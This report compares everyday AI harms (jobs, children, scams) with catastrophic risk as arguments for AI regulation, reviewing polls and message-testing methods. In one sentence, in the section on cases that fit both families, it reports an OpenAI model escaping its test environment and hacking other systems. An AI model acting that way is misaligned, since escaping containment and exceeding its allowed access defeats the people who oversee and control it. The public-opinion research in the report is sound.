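# Everyday AI Harms and Catastrophic Risk as Arguments for AI Regulation

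## What is being compared, and how are such arguments tested?

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) make two kinds of argument. Some point to everyday harms, which AI causes now or will probably cause soon and which people can picture in their own lives, such as job loss, damage to children, scams and deepfakes (fake but convincing pictures, sound or video). Others point to catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes death or disruption on a very large scale because someone misuses it or because people lose control of it. Both groups often ask for the same laws, so campaign groups and researchers have begun to test which argument does more to get those laws passed. Most of the tests come from the United States and Britain and date from 2025 and 2026.

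Consider a law that would make companies test powerful AI systems for safety before release. An advocate could defend it with an everyday harm:

> Teenagers have come to harm after months of talking to chatbots, and their parents found out too late. Companies released these products first and looked for the dangers afterwards. The law should make companies test AI for safety before they release it.

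Or the advocate could use a catastrophic risk:

> Companies are racing to build AI systems that can outthink the people in charge of them. If people lose control of one, they may have no way to switch it off, and everyone could die. The law should make companies test AI for safety before they release it.

Both appeals are invented examples. They are about the same length and end with the same demand, so they differ mainly in their frame, the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes.

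Real appeals are less clear-cut. The best-known warning of catastrophe is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the pollster YouGov put the same sentence to 1,001 American voters that July, and 70% agreed. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed when a student association asked them in 2024. But the sentence names no law. Someone can agree with it and still oppose compulsory testing, or be unmoved by it and favour testing because AI harmed a neighbour's child.

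### Cases that fit both families

A typical everyday harm involves a victim people can imagine and a product they know, and it happens now, whereas a typical catastrophe would affect everyone, involve a system that nobody has built yet and happen in the future. Several subjects that campaigners care about don't fit this pattern.

This report counts AI-aided weapons as a catastrophic risk because the death toll would be enormous, even though a terrorist using AI to design a virus is easy to picture and is a familiar kind of villain. Warning about such weapons is still a different argument from warning about extinction risk, the part of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out (many studies call it existential risk). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a message test by the Seismic Foundation and partners, treated weapons of mass destruction and existential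 risk as separate themes. That was sensible because a poor score for extinction is no evidence that a warning about weapons would also score poorly.

Whether job loss counts as an everyday harm or a catastrophic risk depends on the wording. "AI could take your job" describes an everyday harm, while "AI will put most of the country out of work, and order will break down" describes disruption on a catastrophic scale. In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 57% of the public expected AI to lead to widespread unemployment, so a poll that asks only about "AI and jobs" combines both fears in one number.

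Some arguments also cite real incidents that point towards a future danger. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious sorted its warnings into current, emerging and future problems. The emerging problems included an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked into other systems. The incident is in the past, but it is alarming because it raises the prospect of loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or switch off an AI system. It therefore belongs with catastrophic risk, though an advocate who cites it doesn't have to ask the audience to trust a prediction.

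These cases make it harder to interpret a comparison between one message from each family. The two invented appeals above differ in when the harm happens, how many people it affects, whether a child is involved and how believable the story is. If the first appeal did better, a researcher could not tell which of those differences explained the result. Testing several messages on each theme helps somewhat, and Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three for each of their six themes. But this does not separate the effect of timing from that of scale, because nearly every extinction message describes a future harm to everyone.

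### Four ways an argument can succeed

Suppose that a thousand people read the appeal about teenagers. A researcher could measure preference by asking whether they find it more convincing than the appeal about losing control. She could also ask how much AI worries them. To measure policy support, she could ask whether they favour compulsory testing and report the share who do, or their average score on a scale. To measure mobilisation, which means getting people to act, she could offer them a petition and count the signatures.

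Success on one of these outcomes does not guarantee success on the others, as research on climate change shows. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 short interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured several outcomes in the same experiment. Making climate change feel closer in time and place raised belief in it the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Stirring up negative emotion raised willingness to share a climate fact on social media the most, by 12.1%.

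The researchers also measured effort. Participants could complete up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and each finished page paid for a real tree. No intervention increased the number of pages completed, and several seemed to reduce it, including the negative emotion intervention, which had worked so well for sharing. Length may be part of the explanation, because the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest, and people will spend only a limited time on a survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for length, five other interventions increased tree planting, though some of the negative effects remained.

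Groups can also differ in their support for a policy without differing in how they act. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) found that liberals believed in climate change and supported climate policy more than conservatives did, but it found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in the tree-planting task. People in the Engagious groups backed six proposed AI rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

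Preference is perhaps the least reliable guide to the other outcomes. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that raising people's opinion of a message does not necessarily change their attitude to its subject. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports a set of pandemic studies. In early tests, people rated several messages as significantly more persuasive than a comparison message. An experiment then tested four messages, and all four made people more willing to follow health guidelines than seeing no message did. Across three studies, though, none of the four consistently beat a standard public health message. People's ratings had identified messages that worked, but were much less useful for finding one that worked better than the standard message.

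*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), however, drew on 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This suggests that a campaigner who can't measure votes or letters can compare messages by their effects on attitudes. But the finding applies to changes in attitude after people have read a message, so it doesn't justify treating a preference for a message as evidence of its effect. The pattern also may not hold for every action. The climate interventions differed in length and kind, and the action they failed to increase took real work.

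### How the tests work

Campaigners' judgement is a poor substitute for testing. In a study described in Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), campaign professionals and members of the public predicted the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. The professionals did no better than the public. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance.

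**MaxDiff**, short for maximum difference scaling, is a survey method for ranking a list of items. Each person sees a few messages at a time, usually four or five, picks the strongest and the weakest, and then repeats this with a different set. *The MaxDiff System Technical Paper* (2020), from Sawtooth Software, which sells tools for the method, shows how two choices settle five of the six possible pairs among four messages. If someone picks A as best and D as worst, then A ranks above B, C and D, and both B and C rank above D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. Trippenbach and colleagues showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages from a list of 18, so each person saw each message about three times.

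A statistical model then turns the clicks into scores. It gives every message a number U, for utility, and assumes that the chance of someone picking message i as best from a set is

P(i is best) = exp(Uᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(Uⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the messages in the set. For the choice of worst, the model uses the same formula with the signs of the utilities reversed. The software looks for the utilities that best fit everyone's choices. If four messages have utilities of 1, 0, 0 and −1, the first should win about 53% of the time, each of the middle two 20% and the last 7%.

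Adding 5 to all four utilities would leave every probability unchanged, because the scores are purely relative. This is the method's main limit, since a list of 18 messages would produce a winner and a loser even if all were weak or all were excellent. Sawtooth Software describes an "anchored" version that adds a threshold, for instance by asking after each set whether all, some or none of the items matter to the person. The drawback is that some people say yes more readily than others, a problem ordinary MaxDiff avoids because it never asks for a rating.

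MaxDiff measures preference. Depending on the question, it can also rank harms by how much they worry people, or rules by popularity. It has no control group that saw no messages, so it cannot show that a message changed anyone's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages they found most and least compelling, and interpreted the results as each theme's power to mobilise. That interpretation is a hypothesis about behaviour, and they call for controlled studies of attitudes and actions.

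**A randomised experiment** can test such a hypothesis. For the two invented appeals it would go as follows:

1. The researcher recruits a sample and assigns each person by chance to one of three groups.
2. One group reads the appeal about teenagers and another reads the appeal about losing control. The control group reads nothing, or something unrelated; Vlasceanu and colleagues used a passage from a literary text.
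3. Everyone answers the same questions about worry and about the law, and everyone gets the same chance to sign a petition.
4. The researcher subtracts the control group's result from the result of each other group.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, including things nobody measured, so the message must have caused any gap larger than luck would produce. Of the methods here, only this one can measure an effect on worry, on policy support and on action. It measures action better when the researcher gives people something real to do, because saying "I would be willing to write to my representative" takes no effort. Social Change Lab's trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026 asked about willingness to act and also offered a real petition, which over a quarter signed, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first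 sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

Experiments have weaknesses too. Their results depend on what a message is compared with. The pandemic messages, for example, did better than no message but not better than the standard advice. Most participants also read a message because the survey shows it to them, whereas they might have scrolled past it on a phone, so the results don't reflect how well an appeal catches attention.

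**A dial test** tracks people's reactions while they listen. In the version described in Engagious' *Online Dial Testing*, people watch a video and continuously move a slider between 0 and 100. Software records each person's slider position every second and combines the readings. Later, in an online focus group, a moderator plays back snippets with the results and the group discusses them. Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, traces this old idea to a push-button machine that the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and a colleague from the broadcaster CBS built to record reactions to radio programmes.

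A dial test is good at locating the sentence where a script loses its audience, which neither of the other methods can do, but it is a weak measure of public opinion. Mitchell notes that the groups usually number fewer than 100 people and that organisers often choose them by loose criteria. Moment-to-moment approval may also have little to do with whether a message achieves its purpose. Mitchell retells the story of a television producer who wanted to fire a presenter because ratings dipped whenever he appeared. A researcher pointed out that a man with low visual appeal could still be a good teacher. Order also matters, since a passage tends to score worse after an unpopular one than it would alone. In a script that moves from jobs to extinction, the reading for extinction partly reflects what people heard just before.

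| Outcome | Question in the example | MaxDiff | Randomised experiment | Dial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which appeal is more convincing? | Yes | Seldom, since each person usually reads one appeal | Yes, second by second |
| Worry | How much does AI worry you? | Only which harm worries people more | Yes | Only through extra questions, without a control group |
| Policy support | Do you favour compulsory testing? | Only which rule people like more | Yes | Only through extra questions, without a control group |
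| Mobilisation | Will you sign this petition? | No | Yes, if the study offers a real action | No |

### When most people already agree

Changes in policy support are also hard to measure because many rules for AI are popular before anyone argues for them. The LessWrong essay cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower progress. Support that starts so high has little room to rise, which researchers call a ceiling effect.

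In an invented example, 80% of the control group support compulsory testing, compared with 82% of people who read message A and 81% of people who read message B. In a separate preference contest, 65% of people choose A over B. The two messages are only one percentage point apart in support for testing, but a campaign manager who saw only the contest would conclude that A is far stronger.

Both results can be true because they depend on different people. Of every 100 people, 80 already support the law. All 80 can vote in the contest, so it mostly measures which message existing supporters prefer. Support for the law can grow only among the other 20, of whom message A persuades two and message B persuades one.

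Detecting that one point takes a very large study. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a gap that exists), the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.82 and p₂ = 0.81, the numerator is 7.84 × 0.3015, or about 2.36. Dividing by 0.01² gives about 23,600 people per group, or more than 47,000 for the two messages, not counting a control group. By the same standards, about 85 people would be enough to show that a 65% preference for A is more than luck. With 1,000 readers per message, a respectable size for a survey experiment, the margin of error on the gap would be about 3.4 points either way. Such a study would most likely find "no significant difference", which would not prove that the messages are equally good.

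The ceiling is a large part of why the test needs so many people. Message A persuades a tenth of the people who do not yet support the law, and B persuades a twentieth. Suppose they did the same for an unfamiliar rule that began at 40% support. A would raise support to 46% and B to 43%, and about 4,300 people per group would be enough to detect the difference.

Campaigners should also expect small gaps in persuasiveness between messages. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The differences were real on average but small. Choosing between two AI dangers changes a message more than most of those choices do, so the gaps could be wider for AI, but researchers should not plan a study on that assumption.

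Researchers can detect smaller changes in opinion with the same number of people if they ask how strongly each person supports a rule. A scale from 0 to 100 records a move from lukewarm to firm support, which a yes-or-no question misses. Vlasceanu and colleagues used such a scale with about 5,000 people per group, and estimated their largest gain in policy support at between 2.0 and 3.2 points. Average belief in climate change was already 85.7% before any intervention, which left little room for it to rise, so they also estimated the effects separately for sceptics, the uncertain and firm believers. Many interventions raised belief most among the uncertain. Negative emotion seemed to reduce policy support among people whose initial belief was low or moderate, a drop that was not visible in the overall average.

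Another remedy is to measure something that fewer people already do, such as signing a petition. If a quarter of participants sign, a stronger argument could still persuade some of the other three quarters.

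## Which AI harms already worry the public, and how much regulation do people want?

Most Americans already want more AI regulation, and most worry about both everyday harms and catastrophe. The best recent evidence is three national polls from autumn 2026.

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control should be an "extremely" or "very" important goal for the government, and a similar share said the same of protecting workers (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*). People rated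 each goal separately rather than choosing between them. Democrats and Republicans gave both goals similar importance, although 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. 91% thought it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI.

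In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) supported it, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology.

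Polls from earlier in the year had similar results. In June and July, 68% of respondents told the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% said it had done too much. In May, 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, according to Balara's (2026) Fox News report, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

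### Which harms worry people most?

Ranking the harms requires a poll that asked the same people about several of them in the same way. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close to doing this. Its June and July survey asked 1,320 adults what type of impact AI would have on six areas over the next ten years.

| Area | Expect a negative impact | Expect a positive impact |
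|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 12% |
| Environmental protection | 48% | 15% |
| Education and skills | 40% | 29% |

Privacy clearly ranks first, but the three-point gap between children's safety and jobs could easily be due to chance. The list also leaves out scams and loss of control.

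*Study Report*, by Travis M., covers a longer list of concerns. In October 2025 the research group Clearer Thinking recruited 403 Americans online and asked them to rate 16 concerns from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation, including deepfakes, ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control, then job loss. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and handing more and more control to AI systems ranked lower, but both averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). The sample was small, many neighbouring items scored too close together to rank reliably, and the list had no item on children's safety.

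YouGov found a larger gap in March 2026, when it asked Americans about the effects of technology in general. In that poll, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development, compared with 41% about technology ending the human race. The question covered more than AI, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people view AI.

Some pollsters asked people to choose between AI risks. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters leaned towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two threats to humanity, 52% picked harm by people using AI and 33% picked harm by autonomous AI agents. This suggests that, within catastrophic risk, people worry more about misuse than about loss of control. It doesn't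 show that they worry more about everyday harms, because a person who uses AI to harm humanity could be building a biological weapon.

When people answer in their own words, they often mention jobs and deepfakes. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, job loss was a top concern across parties, and misinformation, including deepfakes, was the second major theme. Loss of control worries the public as well as specialists. GZERO Media (2026) describes an international survey by the research firm Public First in which it was among the most common concerns, alongside job displacement and misuse.

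On balance, everyday harms rank above loss of control in the few polls that compare them directly. But the same people tend to worry about both, rather than splitting into two camps. In the Clearer Thinking study, people who worried more about any one of the 16 concerns tended to worry more about each of the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in a survey of about 5,600 American adults in early 2025. People who agreed with a statement about problems such as bias and privacy tended to agree with one about severe danger from AI. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 with the first statement and 1.2 with the second. Agreement with the first was lower, at 1.0, in a version that set those problems against more speculative harms.

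People can see even everyday AI harms as affecting others more than themselves. When Annenberg asked about people's own jobs in February and March 2026, 29% of adults, or about four in ten of those with a job, were worried about losing work or hours to AI. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* that in April, 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the country, but only 30% thought it hurt their own lives and 43% thought it made no difference to them. Clearer Thinking found that 43% of its participants were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. Many people who respond to a warning about jobs may therefore be thinking of the country and not of their own pay.

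### Why separate polls cannot be ranked against each other

Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while Annenberg found that 58% expected a bad outcome for jobs. These figures don't show that Americans fear extinction more than unemployment, because people can easily be somewhat concerned about a danger they think is unlikely.

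Even questions about the same fear get very different answers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo News. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. The table compares their results with Quinnipiac's and with an earlier YouGov poll (2025).

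| Source of the figure | Date of poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | June 2025 | They are concerned about AI causing the end of the human race | 43% |
| SmarterArticles | October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| SmarterArticles | October 2025 | AI is likely to become too advanced for humans to control | 63% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
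| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Differences in wording and in who took part are a likelier explanation for much of the movement between these polls than changes in opinion. If opinion alone had changed, belief in extinction would have halved in about eight months and fear of it would then have nearly tripled in four. The differences between polls also make it easy to find one that supports any claim. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the public considers catastrophic AI risks unlikely. The Argument's later 27% fits that claim, but the Yahoo News poll from the month before contradicts it.

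Poll results on the pace of AI development may depend on who is asked. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll from the same month in which only half of 1,502 registered voters said it was moving too fast. That poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had targeted. Small changes in wording may also affect the results. In mid-May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. On a similar question about three weeks later, the figures were 71% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents (YouGov, 2026).

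Some questions also combine everyday and catastrophic harms, which a campaigner would want to separate. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for a campaign group, found that 63% of adults believed AI could soon be used in dangerous ways. The question gave both weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. When Navigator asked people for their top two concerns, 44% chose safety and security, ahead of the economy and society at 35% each. The safety and security option covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so it grouped people worried about scams with people worried about extinction.

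### Has fear of losing control grown since 2023?

Two accounts conflict on how concern about loss of control changed up to 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that it was holding steady at around 60%, while a LessWrong essay citing the Seismic Foundation says it fell from 67% to 36%.

Neither account is based on a proper trend, which requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample at least twice. The steady 60% comes from comparing two different surveys, one by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023 and one by Seismic in 2025. Seismic surveyed five countries only once, in June 2025, so its survey can provide at most one of the two figures needed to show the reported fall.

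A gap as wide as 67% to 36% can appear even if nobody has changed their mind. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, but only 38% were very concerned. Comparing the broad figure from one survey with the narrow figure from a later one would wrongly suggest that concern had collapsed. It is uncertain whether such a mismatch produced the 67% and the 36%, and campaigners should not use either account as evidence of a trend.

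Polls that repeated the same questions show no sign that worry about AI has collapsed. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, and most of it measures worry in general. Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried about AI's impact in April 2023 and again in early 2025. A randomly chosen respondent from 2025 would be more worried than one from 2023 about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Nearly all of that rise had happened by the summer of 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited. The share who say it does rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

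The share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, according to YouGov. That is a short period, but Seismic did its fieldwork in the same months.

There is firmer evidence that worry about jobs is growing. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Young adults have also become more negative about AI overall. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of those aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 30% in 2023.

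Fear of losing control of AI may have grown again in autumn 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. Quinnipiac's poll also followed warnings about rogue AI agents. Navigator found that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 11% in August to 16% in September and 21% in October. The increase coincided with these events, but the question was about AI in general, so some of it may reflect concern about jobs or data centres. The polls show at most that worry about loss of control was already common in 2023, probably did not collapse in 2025, and may have risen since.

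### Wide concern, low priority

In the Navigator poll, 21% named AI, triple the 7% in December 2025 but far below the 61% who named inflation and the cost of living. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI. Jain's title says that these people "don't care", which goes too far, because someone worried about paying rent can rank AI third or fourth and still care about it.

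The pattern extends beyond the United States. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, although only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. The foundation's report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) highlights fears of weaker relationships, worse job prospects for people's children and greater inequality. All three are older worries that AI could make worse, which may explain why people are uneasy about AI but rank AI itself low on a list of problems.

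Campaigners have little room to increase general support for guardrails, however they frame the issue, because 91% of people already think guardrails are important and 74% call them "very" important. Neither everyday harms nor catastrophic risk starts with an obvious advantage as an argument, since about 8 in 10 people already give high importance to both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

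More people remain to be persuaded when a proposed rule is strict or costly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), a survey of 5,154 adults, found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated, which leaves about four in ten still to persuade. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose among four views on the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose halting work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Some of the 47% might also accept a halt, since each person could pick only one answer. Still, far fewer people put a halt first than support safety standards, so a message about lost jobs or lost control could be aimed at many more unpersuaded people if it argued for a halt than if it argued for standards.

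## Which arguments win when they are tested side by side?

Two studies, one in the United States and one in Britain, compared everyday harms directly with extinction, and extinction came last in both. Americans most often chose messages about jobs. In the British study, environmental damage increased people's willingness to act the most, and jobs scored a little more than half as high.

### Jobs and children against extinction in the United States

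The American study is the MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They ran it on 20 and 21 October 2025 with participants from five online panels, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

The researchers kept the messages similar in length but varied the tactic. Some stated a risk outright, some appealed to consensus or to what other people think, and some told a story. One of the mental health messages was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but participants only picked the messages they found most and least compelling.

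| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second | People aged 65 and over, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Middling | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often "least" than "most" compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often "least" than "most" compelling | People aged 35 to 44 |
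| Existential risk | Last | People aged 18 to 24, who still ranked it only fourth |

Some invented counts show how such a ranking is calculated. The 1,063 people each answered 15 questions, each showing four messages, which makes 63,780 appearances, or about 3,543 for each of the 18 messages. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks, then divide the result by the number of times it appeared.

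| Invented message | Times shown | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 3,543 | 1,200 | 600 | +0.17 |
| Weapons | 3,543 | 886 | 886 | 0.00 |
| Extinction | 3,543 | 550 | 1,300 | −0.21 |

A message would score +1 if people picked it as best every time they saw it. If people clicked at random, every message would score about zero, because each message in a set of four would get a quarter each of the "best" and "worst" picks. Every question produces one "best" pick and one "worst" pick, so there are 15,945 of each and the 18 scores add up to zero.

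The scores are relative, so the message in last place may still have persuaded readers. Suppose all 18 messages made readers more likely to sign a petition, the jobs message by six percentage points and the extinction message by four. People who sensed that difference could produce the counts in the table. They could also produce the same counts if the jobs message raised signing by one point and the extinction message lowered it by one. Trippenbach and colleagues cannot tell these cases apart because they had no control group and did not measure support for any policy.

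A little evidence suggests that a warning about superintelligence can change people's views. In a pilot study by Wilson, people read one explanatory article that took about three minutes. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These changes were self-reported, and people who have just read a warning may report a change because the question seems to expect one. Still, the result suggests that such arguments affect some people.

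#### How firm is the American ranking?

The study included enough people that big gaps between themes are unlikely to be due to chance. The small number of messages is a greater weakness. The mental health theme had only three, and the one about the AI therapist did badly enough to pull down the whole theme. The other two averaged about zero, which means that people picked them as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Extinction also had only three messages, so its result depends partly on how well the researchers wrote them. The result for the children theme is more reliable because its messages had the most consistent scores of any theme.

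The paper's opening summary overstates the result for extinction by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results, extinction ranked worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. That exception may be due to chance, because the sample included only about 120 people of that age if it matched the adult population.

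Recent news may have affected the scores too. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and living costs raised the score for jobs, and that worries about global security raised the score for weapons of mass destruction. The test ended a few days before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack, so the film itself cannot explain the weapons score.

The argument about jobs did best, but the researchers' focus groups give reason to doubt that it would lead people to act. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own employment as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. People who think this way could find a warning about jobs very compelling and still see no reason to write to Congress.

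Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 as a sign of public interest. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but they were rare even then. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. In August 2025, news outlets covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose with them.

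The timing is weak evidence that one child's death did more to interest people in regulation than two years of warnings about extinction, and the paper calls the search data illustrative. People who worry about losing control of AI may never search for "AI extinction". A lawsuit followed Raine's death, and the legal news alone could have led people to look up AI regulation.

### The British trial of willingness to act

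Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, set out to measure action as well as concern. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, it described a "mobilization gap" between people's worry about AI and their readiness to act on it. The organisation planned experiments in the United States and Britain, each with eight conditions, in which different groups would read about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance or existential risk. The researchers would then record what people intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

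Social Change Lab preregistered its British trial of March 2026. Recording plans in advance leaves researchers less freedom to pick the analysis that gives the neatest result. The figures below are scores on an index of willingness to act, and they come from a secondary source, an online essay by a technology founder who argues that campaigners should not lead with extinction.

| Harm | Score out of 100 |
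|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The essay gives no margins of error and does not explain how the index works. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that Social Change Lab set the strongest harm at 100 and scaled the others against it. If so, the index does not show how large the effects were. Extinction would score 14 if reading about it raised average willingness to act by 0.07 points on a seven-point scale and reading about the environment raised it by 0.50. It would also score 14 if the gains were 0.007 and 0.050, which would hardly matter to a campaign. The essay does not mention a control group either, so its figures cannot show whether reading about extinction made people any more willing to act than reading nothing.

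Some of the gaps could also be due to chance. If the trial divided its 3,467 participants among the eight conditions in the proposal, each group had about 433 people. Suppose that about a quarter of each group signed a petition. The margin of error on the gap between two groups would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 433) ≈ 0.058,

or almost six percentage points either way. A difference between 24% and 28% would then tell a campaigner very little. Answers on a scale would allow finer comparisons, but without the margins of error it is unclear how far to trust the order of jobs and relationships. The much larger gap between the environment and extinction is less likely to be luck.

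The essay reports that over a quarter of all participants signed the petition, but not which harm drew the most signatures, so the order can't be determined from the petition either.

#### The most worrying harm may not be the most mobilising

Two other accounts of Social Change Lab's research rank a different harm first. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Transformer's news report on an AI protest in London, says that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) says that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern and was therefore the most likely to prompt protest.

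If all three accounts describe the same research, people worried most about autonomous weapons but were most willing to act on the environment. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how*, a page by a project that screens campaign messages, cites the trial to warn against assuming that a prominent harm will mobilise people. A British campaigner who chose a subject from a poll of what worries people might therefore choose the wrong one.

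The essay reports that three things moved people from concern to action: anger, a sense that the harm is happening now, and concern for others, especially those they feel responsible for. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

This doesn't establish that making people angrier would make them act. The researchers randomly assigned the harms but could not assign the anger, and people who already distrust technology companies may be both angrier and more willing to sign. Social Change Lab expected anger to matter before the trial. Its 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence put grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement and called anger the most obvious ingredient. The trial's results fit that view, but only an experiment that varied the anger in a message while keeping the harm the same could test it properly.

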